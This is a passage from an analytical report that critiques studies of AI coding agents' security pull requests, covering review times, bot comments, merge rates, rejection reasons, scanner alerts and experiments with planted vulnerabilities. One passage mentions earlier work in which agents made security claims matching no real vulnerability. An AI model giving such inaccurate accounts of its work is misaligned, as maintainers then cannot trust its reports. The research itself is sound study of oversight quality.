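The median time to close in the study was 36 times as long for security pull requests as for others. The researchers call this "review latency", but it runs from when the agent opens the pull request to when a person or bot merges or closes it, so it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. If Copilot opens Dana's pull request on a Friday evening and Tomas approves and merges it on Monday morning after a ten-second glance, the time to close is about 60 hours. If he had spent 40 minutes reviewing it as soon as it opened, the time would have been under an hour.

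The interval also includes time waiting for somebody to start the tests, for a draft to be marked ready, or for the agent to make a correction. Russo avoids the term "decision time" because sometimes nobody makes a decision. A bot may merge the pull request, or a rule may close it automatically after a period of inactivity, and the records don't show which.

Medians also exaggerate the contrast, because agents' pull requests tend to close either almost at once or after hours or days. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in this corpus merged within six minutes of opening, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The comparison group's median is just under seven minutes, near the upper end of the group that closes quickly.

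In a hypothetical group of 100 pull requests, 55 close within ten minutes and 45 take about a day, while in a second group of 100, 45 close within ten minutes and 55 take about a day. The median is a few minutes in the first group and about a day in the second, even though only ten pull requests in a hundred differ. Means are less sensitive to this, and in Siddiq and colleagues' data the means differ by a factor of 2.5.

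Agents' security pull requests took a median of 3.92 hours to close, compared with 7.00 hours for people's security pull requests and 4.41 hours for people's other pull requests. If a longer wait means more scrutiny, reviewers looked less hard at agents' security work than at ordinary changes by people. Yet the merge rates supposedly show that reviewers were stricter with agents' security work. Time to close and merge rate therefore can't both be reliable measures of scrutiny.

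The times also exclude pull requests that were still open when data collection ended, which were about 13% of the security pull requests and 7% of the others. Based on the published shares, about three-quarters of the open security pull requests appear to be Copilot's. Security pull requests therefore probably waited longer than the table shows, though this doesn't explain why they waited.

Siddiq and colleagues do have a reply to the objection that their groups contain different agents. They compared times within each agent, and in all five cases the security pull requests took longer:

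| Agent | Security-purpose, median | Other, median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours | 16.1 hours |
| Copilot | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Claude Code | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Cursor | 65 minutes | 53 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Codex | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

Among pull requests with long descriptions, security work also took longer, with a median of 16.5 hours compared with 5.7 hours for the rest. This is the best evidence in the paper that security work goes through more slowly, and the mix of agents can't explain the differences within each agent. The delays are long enough to matter for Devin, Copilot and Claude Code, but not for Cursor and Codex. A Codex pull request that closes after four minutes, rather than the typical one minute, is still unlikely to have had a thorough security review.

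Differences between repositories could still explain much of this pattern. Russo estimates that about two-fifths of the variation in agents' time to close comes from differences between repositories, even after adjusting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity, language, codebase size and age. For waits of several hours, an agent's typical wait is about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average. Devin's security pull requests took about three times as long as its others. If they went to moderately slower projects, that alone could account for most of the difference.

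Soualhi and Suleiman came closer to a fair test, although they studied deployment files rather than security specifically. They took merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both application code and deployment files such as CI scripts, and paired each with a pull request by the same agent that changed only application code. They also matched the pairs on programming language, part of the project, whether the change included tests, and, closely, the number of application files.

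In AIDev, the median wait was 16.6 hours for pull requests with deployment files and 3.5 hours for those without. But the median difference within the 687 pairs was only 50 minutes. Again, two medians can be far apart when many pull requests merge almost at once. In a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, the 80 pairs showed no significant difference. So even a sensitive kind of change did not reliably wait longer than other changes by the same agent, though these pairs also did not have to come from the same repository.

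### Who wrote the comments?

Siddiq and colleagues argue that the longer waits were not idle time, since security pull requests also drew more than twice as many comments and formal reviews as other pull requests. They were also more likely to receive an explicit request for changes, but these were rare in both groups, at about 0.1 per security pull request and close to zero for the others. The team reports the total number of comments and describes no step that removes those by bots or by the pull request's own author, so the higher comment count may not reflect closer review by people.

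Software writes most of the comments on agents' pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman, using a later release of AIDev, discarded 63.8% of the raw comments as automated before measuring review. Duma and colleagues attributed 71.6% of 39,122 review comments to AI agents. People wrote the other 11,118, but 28% of those were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands or notices for automated tools. That leaves 7,175 comments, or 18% of the total, and even these include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

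If bots wrote the same share of comments in both groups, removing them would lower both averages and leave the ratio unchanged. But the shares may have differed, because the security pull requests were larger and larger changes give a review bot more to comment on. The mix of agents also matters. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Copilot's pull requests averaged 1.25 comments from bots and 1.31 from people, while Codex's averaged 0.02 and 0.05. A group with more Copilot and fewer Codex pull requests will therefore average more comments of both kinds, whatever the pull requests are about.

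The same evaluation found that people's comments clearly outnumbered bots' for every agent except Copilot, which is hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' 71.6%. The two studies may count different kinds of comment or recognise bots differently. Duma and colleagues had to reclassify hundreds of comments from automated accounts that GitHub listed as ordinary users. It's therefore unclear how many of the 2.5 comments on a typical security pull request came from a person.

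Bots could also make comments and waiting times rise together, even if no person looks at the code. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that bots' comments on agents' pull requests mostly prescribe changes, chiefly to fix bugs or to improve tests and documentation. Such comments may delay a pull request by giving the agent more work, and a pull request that stays open longer may collect more of them.

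Removing the author's own comments is hard because GitHub lists a different author depending on the agent. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, while Codex runs from the developer's. If Dana assigns a task to Copilot and then comments "please add a test" on the result, GitHub records a comment by someone other than the author, whereas with Codex she would be the author. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) excludes comments by bots and by the pull request's author, but it does not count a developer who launches a bot-account agent as the author. Copilot and Devin can therefore appear to get more outside attention than Codex when only the launching developer was involved. Developers may also correct Codex in a private session, which leaves no comment on GitHub.

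Visible human involvement varies by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests for exchanges of feedback or changes made directly by a reviewer. At least one of these appeared in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, 25 of Devin's 107, and one of Codex's 167. Copilot and Devin wrote nearly two-thirds of the closed security pull requests in Siddiq and colleagues' study, so those pull requests would show more human involvement than the rest of the corpus even if reviewers ignored whether a change concerned security.

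Comments from the developer who launched the agent have some value as scrutiny, but they aren't an independent check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the average project, the pull request's author was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. The only reviewer was someone other than the author for 4.6% of agent pull requests and 18.7% of human ones. The comparison doesn't separate security changes from other changes.

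The repository explains even more of the variation in comments than in waiting times. In Russo's model, after similar adjustments, differences between repositories accounted for 78% of the variation in whether an agent's pull request received any review or comment. Some projects comment on nearly every pull request and others on almost none. Siddiq and colleagues publish merge rates and times for each agent but not comment counts, so we can't apply even the correction that reduced the merge gap to 3.6 points to the comment gap.

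### Newer pull requests

No one seems to have published a repeat of this comparison with pull requests from 2026. AIDev's later release lacks lists of changed files, but that would not prevent a repeat, because Siddiq and colleagues selected pull requests by their titles and descriptions.

Farrag's data run to the end of September 2026 and would suit the purpose better. They cover agent and human pull requests in the same repositories and leave out comments by bots. But Farrag used them to measure how often reviewers refer to existing code outside the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named such code. These references are relevant to flaws like the one in Dana's login check, whose seriousness depends on code and data that the diff doesn't show. However, Farrag warns that the method misses many references, and the published results don't separate security work from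 other work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that merge times are growing for both agents' and people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests still merge several times faster, but the gap is narrowing. The share of agents' pull requests that receive some review has risen steadily, while review by someone other than the author has grown only modestly. If ordinary pull requests no longer merge within minutes, the 36-fold difference in median times may already be much smaller, even if people treat security changes the same way as before.

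The mix of agents has also changed. Codex dominated the comparison group in 2025, and its pull requests merged quickly and often, which set a high baseline that security work seemed to fall short of. Claude Code has since become far more prominent in public code. It had the largest security gap of the five agents, at 15 points, but that figure is based on only 58 closed security pull requests.

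## Which security changes are accepted, and why are others closed?

Projects merged 61.5% of the agent pull requests with a security purpose that had closed by August 2025. The merge rate ranged from 54% for vulnerability fixes to 70% for configuration and compliance changes. The reasons for closing the rest are less clear, because maintainers often left no explanation.

### Outcomes by kind of change

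Siddiq and colleagues report results for each of their four categories of security work. The expected merge rates in the table, which are not theirs, estimate how often pull requests in each category would have been merged if the outcome depended only on which agent wrote them.

| Category | Closed | Merge rate | Expected from the mix of agents | Median time to close | Mean time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
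| Security feature | 486 | 64.6% | about 61% | 9.95 hours | 106 hours |
| Vulnerability fix | 432 | 53.9% | about 61% | 3.35 hours | 84 hours |
| Configuration or compliance | 127 | 70.1% | about 68% | 0.86 hours | 127 hours |
| Dependency update | 99 | 65.7% | about 58% | 4.36 hours | 83 hours |

The mix of agents in each category matters because their security merge rates differ. Copilot has the lowest rate of the five agents, at 49.6%, and vulnerability fixes make up about half of its security work. Codex has the highest, at 86.6%, and wrote roughly 39% of the closed configuration and compliance pull requests. The estimate divides each agent's closed security pull requests among the categories using the published proportions, then applies that agent's overall security merge rate to each category.

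On this estimate, configuration changes had a high acceptance rate mostly because Codex wrote so many of them. The rate for vulnerability fixes was about 7 points lower than expected from their mix of agents, which is more than chance would easily produce with 432 pull requests. The other three categories did better than expected, but by margins that could be chance.

Fixes of any kind may be harder to get merged than other changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers all 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories and counts open ones as not merged. Projects merged 64% of the bug fixes and 84% of the documentation changes. They merged 43% of Devin's bug fixes and 54% of its new features.

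A vulnerability fix can also fail because the vulnerability does not exist. Rooijendijk and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents made security claims that matched no vulnerability. Their planned study, which has no results yet, will also test whether such claims are associated with pull requests being merged or rejected.

Configuration changes had the shortest median time to close, at 52 minutes, but the longest mean, and some stayed open for weeks. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the times to close as a sign that reviewers inspect new security features most deeply and settle configuration changes quickly. But the differences between categories partly reflect which agent wrote the pull requests. Codex pull requests closed in a median of under six minutes in all four categories, and its large share of the configuration changes lowers that category's median. Devin's security pull requests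 were the slowest to close, and Devin wrote more than a third of the security features.

### No separate figures for login checks or input validation

No published study appears to report merge rates for authentication or input validation changes. The authentication rate would be especially useful here because Dana's pull request changed a login check.

Siddiq and colleagues pooled pull requests that changed authentication or authorization, input validation or logging, or made other security improvements. The group's merge rate was 62.6%, whether or not the stated motive also concerned security. They take this to mean that reviewers respond to security-sensitive code rather than to how the agent describes its aims. Yet pull requests with neither a security action nor a security motive had almost the same rate, 62.5%.

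The numbers also don't fit the study's totals. The four groups in the comparison add up to 2,250 pull requests, but the study found only 1,293 with a security purpose. All four merge rates are above the overall rate of 61.5%, which is impossible if the groups make up the whole. The calculation may have included keyword matches that the researchers had excluded as irrelevant.

*Automated vs. Human Security Patching Patterns in Pull Requests* (Wang, Do and Jermier, 2025), a student project, used a language model to sort agents' security pull requests by the weakness types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software weaknesses. Among 10,001 security pull requests, improper input validation was the most common type, at 24.7%, followed by missing authentication, at 7.9%. The study included only merged pull requests, so it can't show how often projects rejected each type.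 The sorting is also unreliable. Two people checked the weakness types assigned to 99 agent pull requests, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.21).

### What went with a merge

Rabbi and colleagues collected 24 factors for each of their own 675 security pull requests, including its size, the requester's history, the project's popularity and whether the change touched test files. The records date from 15 September 2025. After removing factors that overlapped closely with others, they used the remaining 19 to fit two regressions, one estimating the chance of a merge and the other the time to close.

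The first regression gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of a merge are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

With 354 merges and 219 rejections, the overall odds of a merge were about 1.6. An odds ratio shows how much the odds multiply when one factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds but not the probability, so a 50% chance of a merge becomes 67%, and a 90% chance becomes 95%.

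The requester's past success rate in the project has an odds ratio of 10.13. The rate runs from 0 to 1, so this ratio compares a requester whose pull requests always succeeded with one whose pull requests always failed. A more realistic change, from a 50% record to a 90% record, multiplies the odds of a merge by about 2.5, which would raise a 50% chance of a merge to 72%. If the requester is the account that opened the pull request, this record belongs to the agent for Copilot and Devin and to the developer for the other three agents.

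Rabbi and colleagues also report that requesters opening their first pull request in a project had 4.27 times the odds of a merge. A preference for newcomers would be surprising, and the way the data were coded may explain the result. The researchers replaced infinite success rates with zero. If this set newcomers' success rates to zero, the 4.27 figure compares them with requesters whose earlier pull requests all failed. In that case, newcomers did about as well as requesters with a 63% success rate, which is close to the average.

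The largest odds ratio, 280.26, is for the project's overall merge rate. It applies to a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of that rate, which multiplies the rate by about 2.7, for instance from 30% to 82%. It does not mean that a merge is 280 times as likely in some projects as in others. The odds of a merge are about five times as high in a project that merges 80% of its pull requests as in one that merges 60%, which would raise a 50% chance to 84%. If the researchers added 1 before taking the logarithm, as people often do to avoid the logarithm of zero, the odds are only about 1.9 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. Either way, it is unsurprising that projects that merge most pull requests also merge most security-relevant ones.

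None of the 24 factors covers whether the code was secure, which part of the program it changed, or which agent wrote it. The fit is moderate, with a pseudo-R² of 0.23, where 0 means the factors don't help predict the outcome. The requester's history also matters most beyond security work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) fitted regressions to 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of the outcome for both people and agents.

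The regression on time to close fits better, with an adjusted R² of 0.57. Pull requests closed sooner when the requester had a good record or the project merged most of the pull requests it received. When CI took twice as long, pull requests took about 54% longer to close. Some of this delay is mechanical, since a project may require the checks to finish before anyone can merge.

Pull requests with more comments took longer to close but had higher odds of being merged (odds ratio 1.54 for each unit of the logged comment count). If comments are a sign of scrutiny, pull requests that received more scrutiny were more likely to be merged, other things being equal.

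### Do tests make a merge less likely?

Pull requests that changed test files were less likely to be merged, with an odds ratio of 0.51. Other things being equal, a pull request with a 65% chance of being merged without test changes would have a 49% chance with them. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that agents' tests may be noisy or unconvincing.

Agent pull requests that change tests were also merged less often in a study not limited to security work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,387 agent pull requests that changed Java or Python program code. Projects merged 62% of those that also changed tests and 77% of those that did not. These percentages are not adjusted for the agent or the size of the change.

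Splitting the data by agent changes the picture. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, compared merge rates for all closed agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories:

| Agent | Without tests | With tests | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 72.1% | 1.08 |
| Codex | 86.2% | 85.2% | 0.92 |
| Copilot | 53.8% | 56.8% | 1.13 |
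| Cursor | 75.6% | 71.6% | 0.81 |
| Devin | 60.6% | 44.1% | 0.51 |

The odds ratios are calculated from the published merge rates. Only Devin shows a large drop, and it wrote about a quarter of the closed pull requests in Rabbi and colleagues' sample. Their model doesn't account for which agent wrote each pull request, so the 0.51 might come largely from Devin.

Pull requests with tests also tend to be larger. Devin's had a median of 335 changed lines with tests and 78 without. Rabbi and colleagues' model includes the number of added and deleted lines, but it can't capture everything that makes a large change hard to accept.

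Tests can also result from a difficult review, since a reviewer who doubts a change may ask for tests and then reject it anyway. Haque and colleagues found that 39% of Devin's closed pull requests with tests changed further test files after opening, compared with 4% of Codex's. An agent therefore has no reason to expect a better outcome from leaving tests out of a security fix.

### Why maintainers closed the rest

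Rabbi and colleagues read all 219 rejected security pull requests and assigned each one a main reason for rejection. Two people coded the reasons independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.94.

| Reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85 | 38.8% |
| Inactivity | 27 | 12.3% |
| Introduced bugs or broke interfaces | 23 | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 13 | 5.9% |
| Added no value | 12 | 5.5% |
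| Someone else had already implemented it | 11 | 5.0% |
| Comments too ambiguous to interpret | 11 | 5.0% |
| Failed or insufficient tests | 9 | 4.1% |
| Code style or formatting | 8 | 3.7% |
| Stated distrust of AI-written code | 4 | 1.8% |
| Other | 16 | 7.3% |

Among rejected security pull requests, the largest group has no explanation for the rejection. Agents' rejected pull requests may get even less feedback when they don't concern security. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 by people. They found no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the people's. The agents' share stays at about 69% when weighted to match the mix of agents in the security sample, so the mix doesn't account for the difference between the two samples.

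*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* covers rejected agent pull requests in general and found no reason for 33.1% of 353 rejections, a lower share than for security work. The difference might come from the method, because the study's coders also used CI results as evidence. It is therefore uncertain whether maintainers explain security rejections more or less often than other rejections.

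The published shares imply that Devin wrote 24 of the 27 pull requests closed for inactivity. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that Devin tends to submit changes to inactive repositories, where bots later close them. Nakashima and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that Devin can close its own pull requests. In one of their examples, it did so after seven days without activity. A correct security fix could therefore count as rejected because nobody responded to it within a week.

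Other rejections have little to do with the code either. In 23 of the cases in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the agent or its provider failed, for instance because Copilot reached a request limit. Ehsani and colleagues tried to classify 600 rejected agent pull requests of all kinds and found that 142 duplicated other work. Only 19 were rejected mainly because the implementation was wrong, though another 99 failed automated builds or tests.

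Stated distrust of AI was rare, with four cases among the security pull requests and one among the 545 agent pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues read. In that one, the project's owner labeled Claude Code's work "SLOP". These counts are minimums, because a maintainer who closes an agent's pull request on sight may not explain why, and the pull request would then be counted among those without an explanation.

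### The missing category

The list of 14 reasons has no category for pull requests that contain a security flaw. The list began as a set of reasons for rejecting refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) adapted it to agents' pull requests, and Rabbi and colleagues then added the categories for tests and for code style.

Suppose Tomas had rejected Dana's pull request and written that the change let anyone log in without the right password. The coders would probably have classified the rejection under bugs. If he had closed the pull request silently and written the correct condition himself, they would have classified it under "no explanation" or "already implemented". In that case, the table would not show whether he had spotted the flaw or just disliked the change.

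The lack of a category for vulnerabilities doesn't show that reviewers failed to notice them, because any of the 23 rejections for bugs or the 85 without an explanation could have involved one. But it is weak evidence that maintainers didn't often give a vulnerability as their reason. The coders created new categories for recurring patterns, including one for code style with only eight cases, and would probably have done the same for vulnerabilities.

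*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) reports security comments on 5.59% of 483 rejected agent pull requests and 3.05% of 2,035 accepted ones, which is 27 and 62 pull requests respectively. Pull requests with a security comment were therefore rejected more often than those without one, but most of them still merged. In those cases, the agent may have fixed the problem before the merge, or the reviewer may have been satisfied with an answer.

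### Predicting rejection

Siddiq and colleagues tested whether models could predict rejection from visible signs in a pull request, which would let a tool warn maintainers about troublesome pull requests as soon as they opened. Their dataset had 1,130 closed security pull requests, of which projects had rejected 435. They trained the models on 70% of the pull requests and tested them on the other 339.

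Some models used simple features, such as the number of words in the title and description, whether they contained security keywords, the category of work and the agent. Others used the text itself. The researchers also gave the text to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, without training it for the task.

They scored each model on how well it flagged rejected pull requests, using F1, which combines precision and recall:

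F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, simple features | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, simple features | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Support vector machine, text | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| fastText, text | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DistilBERT, text | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
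| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, four examples | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for this task, had the best F1, 0.64. It found about 110 of the 130 rejected pull requests in the test set, but it also flagged about 100 that projects had merged. Flagging every pull request would have scored 0.55. Flagging every pull request by Copilot or Devin, regardless of content, would score about 0.62 on the full set of closed pull requests. Predicting that every pull request would merge would have been right 62% of the time, and only three of the seven models beat that accuracy.

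DistilBERT processed at most the first 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, of each title and description. A stronger model given the whole text might do better. But the text doesn't show whether a maintainer is on holiday or a colleague is about to submit the same fix. Siddiq et al. also conclude that much of the decision depends on factors outside the pull request.

Pull requests with longer titles were rejected more often, while a security keyword in the title made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that the merge-rate gap shrinks after controlling for description length.

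A model that perfectly predicted which pull requests are rejected would still not be predicting which are risky. The researchers present their models as a way to identify "potentially risky or rejected" pull requests, though they acknowledge that a merge doesn't prove code secure and a rejection doesn't prove it insecure. Training on these outcomes means using good fixes as bad examples if Devin's seven-day timer closed them, and flawed changes as good examples if they were merged because nobody noticed the flaw.

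A maintainer who used such a model to decide what to read first could start with the wrong pull requests. If Dana had given her task to Codex, the agent whose pull requests were merged most often, the faulty login check might have arrived with a 40-word description, and the model would probably have ranked it near the bottom.

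## Do reviewers catch the security flaws?

No published study appears to have measured what share of the security flaws in agents' pull requests reviewers catch, which would require knowing about every flaw, including those nobody noticed. Scans of pull requests from 2025 show that projects merged changes with security alerts about as often as changes without them, but many alerts may be harmless. In experiments where researchers planted the vulnerabilities and so knew what there was to find, most reviewers missed everything except a textbook flaw, unless someone had told them to look for security problems. But agents did not write the code in those experiments.

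### Scanning before and after the change

Rabbi and colleagues ran the security scanner Semgrep on their 675 security-purpose pull requests. A project may have had alerts before an agent changed it, so they scanned each project twice, once as it was just before the pull request's branch split off and once with the proposed changes. They counted only alerts that were missing from the earlier version.

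In 104 pull requests (15.4%), the agent's changes added at least one alert. There were 853 new alerts in all, and the most common types were:

- **Slow regular expressions (306).** Certain inputs can make a text-matching pattern run for so long that an attacker can tie up the server.
- **Command injection (110).** Text from a user can end up in a command that the operating system runs.
- **Path traversal (87).** An attacker can reach files outside the intended folder.

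This ranking depends on very few pull requests. Fifteen Copilot pull requests, all rejected, produced 289 of the 306 alerts about regular expressions and 92 of the 110 about command injection. Among merged pull requests, path traversal was the most common alert type, with at least 57 alerts.

Rabbi and colleagues report the share of flagged pull requests for each agent and outcome. Adding up their figures gives these totals:

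| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new alert | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Projects merged 51 of the 80 closed pull requests with a new alert (64%) and 303 of the 493 without one (61%). The rates stay similar after accounting for the mix of agents. If projects had merged each agent's flagged pull requests as often as its other security pull requests, we would expect about 48 merges instead of 51. Projects merged all 15 closed Codex pull requests that had an alert and rejected 16 that had none.

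With only 80 flagged pull requests, the true merge rate for flagged changes could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower than for the others to 14 points higher. The higher share among open pull requests may mean that maintainers hesitate over flagged changes, or only that unfinished work has more unresolved problems. Copilot, whose pull requests start as drafts, wrote 15 of the 24 flagged pull requests that are still open.

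### What an alert does and doesn't prove

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that reviewers often miss recurring weaknesses in the patches they merge. Their scan is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because nobody checked whether the alerts pointed to real flaws. For example, a slow regular expression matters only if an attacker can choose the text it processes, so a maintainer who knows that the text comes from the project's own settings file can reasonably merge the change. Similarly, an unusual file path matters only if an outsider can influence it.

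For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and two other tools on commits by AI coding tools. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and found that about 86% were real. But 89% of all the issues in the study were "code smells", such as unused variables, and only 4.7% concerned security. A random sample of 99 would contain about five security alerts, too few to estimate what share of security alerts are real.

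Rabbi and colleagues also don't specify which version of each pull request they scanned, which affects how to interpret their counts. If they scanned the first version, the agent may have repaired some of the flaws before the merge. If they scanned the last version, the counts exclude any flaw that a reviewer spotted and had repaired, so reviewers might have caught many flaws in the 303 merged pull requests that look clean.

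Scanners also overlook flaws like the one in Dana's login check, so a clean scan doesn't show that the reviewer had nothing to find.

### Agents' code and people's code

Kraishan also searched people's pull requests from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025, for patterns of insecure code. At least one pattern matched in 4.6% of 1,225 human pull requests, compared with 2.9% of the agents', a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Apart from leaked credentials, which a later section covers, the clearest difference was in code that runs text as a program, which appeared in 0.8% of people's pull requests and 0.2% of the agents'.

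The average for agents again depends heavily on Codex, which wrote 59% of the agent pull requests in this analysis. The patterns matched 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of Codex's and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's pull requests also had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more text to match. Per added line, the difference in match rate between each agent and people was negligible.

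Bots or agents may also have written some of the "human" pull requests, because Kraishan drew them from the AIDev sample that Duma and colleagues had to clean.

These figures describe what agents and people submitted, whether or not a project merged it. To see what happened after a merge, Kraishan looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change, over the following 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
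|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | not stated separately | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the Codex and Devin rates differ from the human rate by more than chance would easily explain. But the human pull requests come from 810 repositories, and at least 45% of the Codex pull requests in the table come from other repositories, where maintainers may have different habits.

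The method is also approximate. Kraishan searched for commits that had a revert-like message and touched the file the pull request changed most. This could count a commit that undid someone else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a maintainer rewrote the code without describing it as a revert.

Revert rates have a more basic weakness as a test of security review. Projects revert changes for many reasons, such as a broken build or a change of plan, and they revert a change because of a vulnerability only after somebody discovers it. If Tomas approved Dana's faulty login check and nobody exploited it for three months, his approval would count as a success.

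### Why the scans give such different rates

Kraishan's 2.9% and Rabbi and colleagues' 15.4% come from the same corpus. Liu and colleagues found a still lower rate in newer data: 5,142 of 302,579 commits, or 1.7%, introduced at least one security alert. The three studies searched different code for different things:

| | Kraishan | Rabbi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with an alert | 2.9% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
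| Unit | Pull request | Pull request | Commit |
| Subject of the change | Any | Security | Any |
| Patterns | Eight weakness types | Semgrep's default rules | Semgrep rules |
| Code searched | Added lines in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript | Whole project, many languages | The same three languages, without tests or settings |
| Dates of the changes | December 2024 to July 2025 | December 2024 to July 2025 | Mostly mid-2025 to early 2026 |

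Kraishan's eight types don't include slow regular expressions or unsafe format strings, which together make up 44% of Rabbi and colleagues' alerts. Security work also involves more of the code that scanners check, such as file handling and user input. For example, an agent that adds a check on file names has to write code that handles file names, which may be enough to trigger a path traversal rule.

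The difference in units also matters because the pull requests in Rabbi and colleagues' study contained about four commits each. If every commit had an independent 1.7% chance of adding an alert, about 7% of four-commit pull requests would add at least one.

These percentages don't measure the share of agents' pull requests that are vulnerable. They can still help compare groups within one study, such as merged and rejected changes, because the scanner's errors affect both groups. A higher rate in one study than in another may only mean that the researchers used more rules.

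### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Researchers can measure how often reviewers notice a flaw by planting one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 volunteers to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Of the volunteers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told them the study was about code review and didn't mention security.

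Each participant received one of two versions, both with a flaw in how the program handled input. One version built a database query by joining pieces of text, so an attacker could enter text that changed what the query did. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other version accepted a quantity without checking that it was positive, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws were visible in the changed code, and neither required special expertise to repair.

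Of the 80 reviewers given the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given the unchecked quantity. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked quantity. The remaining 60 participants, 41% of the total, never found the flaw they had been given.

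The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half the participants in each group found, so those whose code had the unchecked quantity were not simply paying less attention. Eight of those who never found the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

A follow-up experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they are asked to look for security problems from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line change that let users register for a website. The change had two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

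The researchers divided the participants into four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to focus on security. Of those three, one had no checklist, one had a general checklist with 22 items, and one had a shorter checklist with seven items chosen to suit this change.

The results of the two experiments, leaving out the checklists, were:

| Planted flaw | Asked to look for security problems? | Reviewers | Found it |
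|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 80 | 65% |
| Unchecked quantity | No | 66 | 21% |
| Password written to a log | No | 33 | 3% |
| Password written to a log | Yes | 41 | 46% |
| Weak password scrambling | No | 33 | 21% |
| Weak password scrambling | Yes | 41 | 61% |

Across both flaws, reviewers without instructions found 12% of what they could have found, and reviewers with instructions found 54%, about four and a half times as much. Braz and colleagues say that instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds, not detection rates. The 3% detection rate for the password in the log comes from one reviewer out of 33, so the true rate could be several times higher, but most reviewers would still have missed it.

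The checklists made no significant difference to whether participants caught the two flaws, even though both contained items that pointed to them. Participants with the seven-item list did no better on the log file than those who had only the one-sentence request.

In the group without instructions, people most often said they had missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. They most often attributed missing MD5 to a lack of knowledge or experience. Asking people to think about security can redirect their attention but can't give them knowledge they lack, and about four in ten of those who were asked still missed MD5. Three people in the group without instructions thought that finding the weak hashing wasn't their job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

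The effect of the request suggests a pull request's title may matter. A title such as "Fix SQL injection in search" reminds the reviewer to think about attackers, but "Fix crash when single sign-on users submit the login form" does not, even though that change alters the login check. Reviewers may therefore be least alert to security-sensitive changes that are titled as ordinary bug fixes. The before-and-after scan can't test this because it covered only pull requests whose purpose was security.

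### Which flaws escape in a real project

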